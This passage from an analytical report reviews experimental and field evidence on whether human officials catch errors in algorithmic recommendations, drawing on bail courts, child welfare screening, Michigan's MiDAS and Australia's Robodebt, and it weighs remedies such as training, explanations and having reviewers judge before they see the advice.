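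Among participants who could adjust the recommendations, final predictions were off by 18.3 percentiles after advice from the algorithm and by 17.7 after advice from a person, a difference that was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that adjustment reduced accuracy, but not that people handled the algorithm's advice worse than a person's. The only clear sign of automation bias was that when participants changed a recommendation, they changed it by less if it came from the algorithm.

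The loss of accuracy came from where participants intervened, not from rubber-stamping. They changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, even though the software had already filled in the answer and they only had to accept it. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, which missed the true rank by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60 per cent of these, compared with 64 per cent of the others (p = 0.02). When they intervened, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3, also a significant difference. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an "emergency brake".

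That conclusion needs a qualification, because the participants had only the information the model had. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, the model would be badly wrong, but nothing in the profile would reveal it. Participants may therefore have been unable to spot many of the largest errors. Allegheny's call screeners, by contrast, also have the caller's account.

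The sample was unusual too. More than half the participants were students at ETH Zurich, a leading technical university, and their average age was 24. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might adjust recommendations more skilfully than their participants did, but might also rely less on good advice, which would reduce accuracy.

The participants still supported human oversight. When asked whether a human should remain in the loop for important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average.

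### When the advice fits a prejudice

An average error rate does not show which people the errors affect. In their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen measured how far the model's estimate moved participants' predictions for Black and White defendants, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its estimate). When the model rated a defendant as more dangerous than unaided participants did, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. When it rated a defendant as less dangerous, its influence was almost the same for both groups.

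Participants showed a similar imbalance when they departed from the model's estimates. They raised the estimate for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of White ones, and lowered it for 29 per cent of Black defendants and 37 per cent of White ones.

Prejudice is only part of the explanation. Once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics, race had no significant effect on these departures. Participants were reacting to things like earlier convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the model had already counted. Counting them twice made the predictions harsher for Black defendants, even if no participant intended it. Race still helped explain why the model had more influence when its estimate was the higher one.

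Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, separated general deference from prejudice more directly in a series of experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

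A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was the same for algorithmic and human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence. A check that looked only at how often reviewers agree with an algorithm would not detect it, because reviewers could accept unjustified warnings about minorities while rejecting unjustified warnings about everyone else.

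When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, however, they found no selective adherence, and again no general deference to the algorithm. They suspect that the officials were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to check childcare benefit claims. If that explanation is right, officials' resistance to biased advice may depend on how fresh such a scandal is in their minds.

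A different danger arises when reviewers are supposed to stop an algorithm from discriminating. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave them AI recommendations and asked them to make hiring or lending decisions. Interviews and workshops followed.

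The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that professionals were just as likely to follow an AI system whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair. A "fair" system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove the influence of the professionals' own biases. In interviews and workshops, the researchers found that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

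This is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to stop discrimination. Even careful reviewers may miss it, because discrimination often shows only as a pattern across many decisions. A recommendation to reject one woman may look reasonable to the person checking it, even if the system rejects women far more often than equally qualified men. Finding the pattern requires analyzing many outputs together.

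The result comes from private hiring and lending, so it may not hold in government. Benefits officials have no profits to protect, and their agency may give them clearer instructions about equal treatment. But they would still have the same difficulty seeing a pattern when they review cases one at a time.

### How a score changes what people weigh

Many official decisions require weighing competing goals, so they have no single right answer against which to count errors. A judge deciding whether to hold someone before trial must weigh the risk of release against the defendant's liberty, and two judges who agree on the risk may reasonably disagree about the decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked whether a risk score changes only people's estimate of the risk or also how much weight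 they give it.

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people through Mechanical Turk for two simulated government tasks, pretrial detention and government loans for home improvement. Some participants estimated a defendant's or applicant's risk, while others decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the applicant. Within each group, some saw a risk assessment and some did not. This let Green and Chen compare decisions about people whom participants would have considered equally risky.

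The loan task produced the clearer result. The score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent and made the estimates more accurate. Had participants weighed risk as before, they should have rejected fewer applicants, but the rejection rate did not change significantly (22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it). Participants had become more cautious at almost every level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 per cent chance with it.

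Green and Chen used simulations to estimate how much this caution raised the rejection rate. If the score had improved only the estimates of risk, participants would have rejected 14.9 per cent of applicants. With the extra caution included, they rejected 23.2 per cent.

In the pretrial task, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, so they became more lenient towards defendants who seemed safe and harsher towards those who seemed dangerous. The simulations suggest that this shift lowered detention overall but helped White defendants more, widening the gap between the detention rates of Black and White defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Green and Chen estimated the effects on loans and on the racial gap using models fitted to the experiment and did not observe them directly.

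The participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although their own decisions depended more on risk. So if an agency's staff say they treat a score as one factor among many, they may be sincere but mistaken.

Mandates that tell officials to use their discretion assume that the score informs an official's judgment without changing her priorities. If Green and Chen's result holds outside the laboratory, that assumption is wrong, and introducing a risk assessment could make a loan programme less generous even though no legislature or minister decided that it should be.

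### How far the results apply to officials

Most participants in these experiments were not officials, and nobody went to jail or lost a benefit because of their decisions. Green and Chen (2020) accept that officials have specialised knowledge and a professional identity that affect how they respond to a score. They still expect much of the behaviour to carry over to officials, because other researchers have found that judges and financial professionals are prone to many of the same biases as everyone else.

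They also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. The experiment could not show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk, but it shows that a score can widen differences in how even trained judges treat defendants.

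Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how well people and AI worked together. This supports applying results from lay participants to professionals, but only weakly, because the pooled experiments varied so much in other ways that the analysis could have missed a real difference.

Expertise may also change the kind of mistake people make. Green and Chen cite research in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people did. An experienced caseworker might be less inclined to defer to a wrong score but more inclined to dismiss a right one. Whether she reduces errors overall would then depend on the ratio in the formula, which we can't infer from her experience alone.

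The biggest difference between the experiments and real government offices is probably the information reviewers have. Sele and Chugunova's participants had only what the model had. Green and Chen's pretrial participants in 2019 had the model's five facts plus the defendant's race and sex, which offered little legitimate help. These experiments therefore test whether people can improve on an algorithm by thinking harder about the same facts, and people mostly cannot. The experiments do not test the best argument for review, which is that an official may know something the algorithm doesn't, as Allegheny's screeners may after hearing the caller.

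Working conditions can make automation bias more or less likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people were less prone to it when they were accountable to others for their decisions, and they suggest that this matters for judges and other officials in the public eye. Time pressure and complex tasks can increase it. Officials' responses also vary with the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

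Experiments can also test advice against a definite answer, such as a student's rank in a maths test. Officials may not have one, because people can disagree about questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it may understand fairness differently, so the reviewer has no settled standard for judging an output wrong. They conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision or that a particular form of oversight encourages it. Such an expert would presumably rely partly on experiments like these.

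Short experiments cannot show how reliance changes over time. Half of the participants in Green and Chen's 2019 study finished within 12 minutes, and Sele and Chugunova did not tell their participants during the task whether their predictions were right. An official may use the same tool for years, and could come to trust it too much after hundreds of sound recommendations or stop trusting it after one notorious mistake. Either change would alter both c and f, so an agency that measured them when it introduced the tool would have to measure them again later.

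The form of the advice also matters. The participants in Zurich and on Mechanical Turk received advice as a number, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from before July 2023. Agencies can now ask a language model for a written recommendation with reasons. Checking those reasons against the file might help a reviewer catch a mistake, but a fluent argument can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing than a score would. Error rates measured with scores are therefore a poor guide to how well officials would review a language model's advice.

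## What happened when courts and agencies reviewed algorithmic advice

Real decisions are a better test of human review than most experiments, which leave out what officials know about a case beyond the algorithm's inputs. Green drew on both experiments and real decisions when he wrote that the "vast majority" of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms as mandates expect. He cites American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. He also cites London police, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

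Field studies of courts and child welfare agencies show more mixed results than his phrase suggests. They are also harder to interpret than experiments, because officials' decisions determine which mistakes anyone can see.

### Why a judge's overrides are hard to score

Suppose a risk assessment recommends detaining a defendant before trial and the judge releases him. If he misses court or the police arrest him again, the override looks like a mistake. If the algorithm instead recommends release and the judge detains him, he cannot miss court or commit a crime outside jail, so nobody learns whether release would have been safe. The judge's decision determines which cases have a known outcome, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

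One remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but this presupposes an answer to the question under study, which is whether judges' extra information improves their decisions. Suppose a judge detains one of two men with identical scores because the police report says he threatened a witness. If the threat is a real sign of danger, the assumption makes her look too harsh. If she instead detains him for something irrelevant, such as his appearance, the assumption may be about right.

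Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined what share of bail judges in one city did worse than the algorithm. The share ranged from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about the missing outcomes of every detained defendant.

Judges may also have aims other than preventing the event that the algorithm predicts. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judging (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), calls this the omitted payoff problem. The problem is fairly small in bail decisions where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. It is much larger in sentencing, where judges also consider what punishment the offender deserves. A sentence that looks like a bad prediction may instead reflect the judge's view of what the offender deserves.

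### A city where most overrides did harm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of defendants, and releasing everyone else.

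The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. The algorithm recommended release far more often, so more than half of all overrides were decisions to detain, and nobody could observe the results of those decisions.

A cautious judge will see less misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. To separate skill from caution, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the court had instead released the 85 with the lowest risk scores.

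Some of those 85 had been detained, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, which let the researchers see how almost all of that group behaved when free. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this at different scores to estimate what the algorithm would have achieved at each judge's release rate.

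On average, the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

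One result suggests that judges were often detaining the wrong people. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent, but it would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, the detained defendants were less likely on average to commit misconduct than those released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, roughly 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free. The 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one point, so the gap between the two rates could be due to chance.

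The main finding, that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, is more robust. When the researchers relied less on extrapolation, the figure was still at least 87 per cent. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, it was 91 per cent, which makes it unlikely that the judges were accepting more minor offences to prevent serious ones. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 per cent in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

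These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore good evidence about quick review of a file, but weaker evidence about judges who hear both sides. It also compares judges who have an algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it does not show how the same judges would have done without one.

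### The judges whose overrides helped

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well (correlation 0.64). The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants who posed the same risk.

To find out what set them apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The low-skill group contained judges with at least a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the high-skill group contained the rest. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who may have done slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, though, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

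The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. They did not differ significantly in experience, sex, race or party. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The report they received included the defendant's address, details of the charges, and any aggravating factors noted by a pretrial services officer, such as a threat to a witness. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who lived out of state or had no telephone number, though neither fact helped much in predicting risk. They were also more willing than high-skill judges to release people with aggravating factors, which were useful predictors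 of risk.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a model of each judge that predicted the judge's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. High-skill judges made better decisions than their models, so whatever they added to those inputs was useful. Low-skill judges made worse decisions than their models, and would have done better by applying their own habits consistently.

Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After they heard a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while that of high-skill judges did not change. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a survey of the judges found that low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race,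 while high-skill judges gave more to drug use and ability to pay bail. Consistent with this, low-skill judges were more likely to require monetary bail, and high-skill judges were more likely to order supervision or treatment.

Closer public attention did not make overrides more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct hardly changed. A judge who follows the algorithm just before an election may be protecting herself from criticism rather than reconsidering the defendant's risk.

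Recommendations to release can have a similar effect. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, which could mean that a judge feels safer releasing someone when she can point to official advice.

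### A county where the judge did better than the score

The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to human judgment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial, describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used interim data from 1,891 cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone.

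The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial tool that uses age and about eight facts about criminal history. The county combined the tool's scores with local rules to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the arrested person without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw the scores and the recommendation. In the others, researchers knew what the algorithm would have recommended, but the judge did not.

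| Judge's decision and the algorithm's recommendation | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, algorithm a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but hardly changed the overall rate of cash bail, which was about 25 per cent in both groups.

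Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Let *m* be the share of all cases with the first error, and *b* the share with cash bail. Let *r* be the unknown share of people who would miss court or be arrested if everyone received a signature bond.

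The judge gave signature bonds to *m* of the troublesome people, so the other r − m must have received cash bail. The share who received cash bail unnecessarily is then b − (r − m). Adding the two kinds of error gives:

m + b − (r − m) = 2m + b − r

A random draw decided which cases came with a recommendation, so *r* should be about the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it out. The researchers can therefore measure whether the recommendation reduced errors even though they can't measure either group's error rate. The method assumes that the recommendation affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour.

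The recommendation did not significantly reduce the judge's errors, whether the outcome was missing court, a new arrest or a new arrest for violence. The judge followed it in about three-quarters of cases, but would have made the same decision without it in most of those cases.

No defendants were left to the algorithm alone, so comparing it with the judge was harder. The researchers knew what happened when the judge gave a signature bond against the algorithm's advice, but not what would have happened if she had followed its advice in cases where she demanded cash bail instead. They therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have achieved. Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violence. Its main error was recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.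 A large language model also did worse than the judge.

The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the findings from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had designed them, which called for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the judge. The judge may have done better because officials had set the cut-off too low, rather than because she was better at recognising dangerous defendants.

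If so, the county could have removed much of the algorithm's disadvantage by changing the cut-off. Until then, a judge who was free to ignore the advice would have spared many people from having to raise bail money. People who think a missed court date is much worse than unnecessary bail might still prefer the harsher recommendations.

### Overrides that serve other aims

Virginia's sentencing reform shows why an override that defeats an algorithm's purpose may not be a mistake. In the early 2000s the state gave judges a risk assessment intended to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but also systematically departed from the recommendations. Overall, the study detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

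The scores did influence individual sentences. In a summary of an early version of the study, Doleac (2019) reported that defendants who scored just above the low-risk cut-off were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it. The two groups are very similar, so the risk label probably caused the difference.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, employment, marriage and race all helped predict when Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied, which is hard to defend. Age is a more difficult case because young people are more likely to reoffend, and so tend to get higher risk scores, but many judges think their youth makes them less blameworthy. A judge who shows leniency for that reason is pursuing a legitimate aim that the algorithm doesn't account for.

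Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the algorithm strictly would have reduced imprisonment and shortened sentences, with slightly more reoffending. This result is more tentative than those of the bail studies because the simulation doesn't solve the selective labels problem. It assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Green cites an earlier version of this research as evidence that judges override algorithms in harmful ways. The racial pattern supports him, but whether the other overrides were harmful depends on whether one thinks sentencing should follow risk.

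Caseworkers' overrides can also reflect what help is available. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) compared decisions about housing for homeless people in St. Louis with a standard rule that the researchers inferred from past assignments. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards scarce housing when places became free, and made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers could not tell whether staffing and intake schedules caused the calendar pattern, and did not measure whether the overrides were right. Even so, an agency would misread such data if it treated every override as a disagreement about the client.

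Across the court studies, deference to algorithms was not the main problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges relied too much on algorithms, and note that the influence of Virginia's scores fell over time. They conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They also describe a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies that associated risk assessments with small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

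### What child welfare workers could see

Child welfare provides the best evidence that front-line staff can catch an algorithm's errors. After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, a technical fault led the software to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so call screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores.

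This let the researchers avoid the selective labels problem. They could compare the score on the screen with the one the tool should have shown, so they did not need to know what would have happened to children whose cases the county closed. Screeners, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

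The screeners had the caller's account and could also look up the family's records themselves. If the software had miscounted earlier reports about a family, for example, a screener who opened the file might have noticed that the score looked odd.

The result applies most directly to mistakes that leave a visible mismatch between the score and the file. Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong if the model gives some fact too much weight or was trained on biased records. Comparing displayed scores with corrected ones cannot show whether screeners catch those errors, because the corrected scores would contain them too.

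For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues examined four years of Allegheny's screening decisions and interviewed the workers. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and White children was 9 per cent with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 per cent if the county had simply followed the tool. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool missed, such as the details of the allegation.

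Workers could narrow the gap without making more accurate decisions, either by closing cases about Black children who were in danger or by opening unnecessary investigations of White families. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy was less clear and depended on how they measured it. The 20 per cent gap is also a calculated figure, not one the county observed.

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in Colorado. Teams of workers who decided which reports to investigate saw the algorithm's score for some reports and not for others. Grimon and Mills compared how often children in the two groups went to hospital with injuries. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency has investigated a family, so this measure largely avoids the selective labels problem.

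Children whose scores the teams could see had roughly 30 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. The teams did not simply follow the scores. Their notes suggest that having a score let them spend more of the discussion on other features of the report. This is encouraging evidence for giving skilled workers an algorithm, and it measures harm to children more directly than the Allegheny studies do. But it compares teams with and without the tool, so it does not isolate the effect of overrides. Injuries serious enough for hospital are also rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

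### Two agencies that cut back human checks

Michigan and Australia instead removed staff from decisions they had previously checked. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which searched claims for signs of fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer in time, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone reading the file. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire because the agency had posted it to online accounts they no longer used. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, and the state collected them by seizing wages and tax refunds.

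The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85 per cent of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong.

These figures are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims, so they do not measure fraud that the system missed. They also do not prove that staff made the difference, because the agency did not choose at random which cases staff saw and may have given them cases with stronger evidence.

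But if both sets of cases started with the same share of false accusations, 85 out of every 100 accusations would be false and 15 true. If staff upheld all the true ones, and 44 per cent of the accusations they upheld were false, they upheld about 12 false ones and threw out the other 73. On these assumptions, review stopped most of the errors, but nearly half of the remaining fraud findings were still wrong. The figures could therefore support both the claim that review protected many people and the claim that it was far from good enough.

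Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, had a simpler flaw. From 2016 the government compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their annual tax records. When the two did not match, it often divided the year's income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one.

A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and receive benefits in the second half. Averaging would show income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. She would appear to owe money even though she had reported her income correctly, and she would have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

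Before the automated scheme, officials looked into mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the scheme could start that many in a week. A federal court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

An official who had obtained the pay records would have caught many of these errors, because the records showed when the person had worked. Robodebt is good evidence that removing a check can be disastrous when the check adds facts the computer lacks. It is weaker evidence that reviewers help when they see only the computer's calculation. Someone told to confirm that the software had averaged the income correctly would have approved debts that had no legal basis. Some staff raised concerns about the scheme, but they could not change the method, and it continued until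 late 2019.

### When reviewers helped

In the favourable cases, reviewers usually had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the family's file, and Australian officials could get pay records. But the bail judges show that more information is not enough. The stronger and weaker judges had the same reports, and the weaker ones would have made better decisions if they had ignored much of what they read.

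It also helped reviewers when the algorithm's errors were easy to see or ran in one direction. The fault in Allegheny's system could produce a score that did not match the file. Dane County's recommendations were often too harsh, so a judge could correct for this by being more lenient across the board, without working out which recommendations were wrong. Reviewing is much harder when an algorithm ranks people fairly well and its remaining errors are scattered among cases that look alike, as the mid-Atlantic city's judges found.

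Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms fits those judges well. It does not fit Allegheny's screeners, and Dane County's judge did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The field studies are also too few, and too concentrated in American bail courts and child welfare offices, to support a claim about the "vast majority" of reviewers. They support the narrower claim that the power to override an algorithm does not in itself make decisions more accurate, and that whether it does in a given office depends on what reviewers know, how well they use that knowledge and what kind of mistakes the algorithm makes. Even within one court, where judges worked from the same reports, some judges' overrides prevented misconduct while most judges' overrides added to it.

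## Whether training, explanations and better design can repair review

Review may fail because agencies do it badly. They may give officials too little time, not show them how the algorithm goes wrong, and display its answer before they have read the file. If so, agencies need to improve review, but the mandates can stay. To work, a remedy has to help reviewers correct more of the wrong outputs without overturning too many of the right ones.

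### Training and warnings

Training can teach reviewers what to look for. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends showing reviewers cases the system got wrong and teaching them how it works, what they are allowed to do about its outputs and which kind of mistake matters most. The paper cites research on industrial process control in which experiencing a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

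Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also expect this kind of training to help. But they note, following Green, that training people and showing them how confident the system is have had inconsistent benefits. Professional experience doesn't guarantee accurate review either. In a study that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and wrong suggestions made both experienced and inexperienced radiologists less accurate.

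Reviewers may forget what they learned in training if they rarely see an error afterwards. Airport security addresses this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS gives no figures for its effect. A benefits agency could similarly plant claims with recommendations it knows are wrong, which would also let it count how many its staff catch.

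Warnings are a weaker remedy because telling a tired official that she may rely too much on the computer does not give her more time. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that psychologists see automation bias mainly as a problem of attention.

A warning can also make people distrust sound advice. The hypothetical reviewer who corrected 30 per cent of wrong outputs and overturned 5 per cent of right ones left 115 errors in 1,000 claims. If a warning raised those shares to 40 and 8 per cent, she would correct ten more errors but create 27 more, leaving 132.

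### Explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check besides the answer. If the computer recommends refusing a claim because of the claimant's March income, the reviewer can look for that month's payslip. But explanations can also mislead. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations.

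Other experiments disagree about whether explanations help. EDPS cites one suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. It cites another in which explanations increased over-reliance. This may be because an explanation helps only if it makes the error easier to see, rather than merely sounding sensible. EDPS adds that explanation tools usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal when a case is beyond what it can handle.

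Systems built from explicit rules should be easier to check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies one such system, Avola, which caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies written law that has been translated into a set of rules, and legal experts check the translation. In principle, a caseworker can trace a refusal to a particular rule and fact, but she still has to find out whether the fact is true and the rule is lawful. Robodebt's averaging produced unlawful debts for years, although the method was easy to follow.

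### Deciding before seeing the advice

When officials see the algorithm's answer first, they can anchor on it and adjust too little. Asking them to record their own judgment first might prevent this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in two experiments that imitated RisCanvi, the system Catalonia uses to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. RisCanvi shows officials its estimate, and they confirm or change it.

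In the first experiment, 150 lay people from Spain judged three criminal defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

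In the third case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong rating. After the people who judged first saw the rating, only 43.2 per cent of them were right. That was not significantly more than the 34.2 per cent of the other group who were right when they confirmed or changed the rating.

Of the 74 participants who judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the wrong rating, and 32 gave the right answer. The other 32 must have chosen the one remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt, so half of those who disagreed with the wrong rating hedged.

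People who judged before seeing the ratings also missed the benefit of correct ones. In the two cases where the ratings were correct, 63.2 per cent of those who had seen them judged both defendants correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who had not.

The second experiment gave 260 Spanish speakers from several countries nine cases with clearer witness statements. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, and the AI rating was wrong in three cases. When the statements in those three cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI rating gave an average of 18.1, and people who had already seen it gave 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Judging first again protected people's judgments from wrong ratings, and this time it did not make their judgments significantly worse when the rating was right.

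But the benefit disappeared once everyone had seen the advice. When participants confirmed or changed the ratings, only 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first and 29.5 per cent of the others gave the right answer in all three cases where the rating was wrong.

Some other experiments are more encouraging. In one by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw it before making their own estimate or never saw it. Even so, an agency cannot rely on the order of steps alone to protect the official's first judgment. Agudo and colleagues suggest having the official decide, the AI give a second opinion and a third party settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement, and paying the extra staff would use up some of the savings agencies hope for.

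### Sending only uncertain cases to a reviewer

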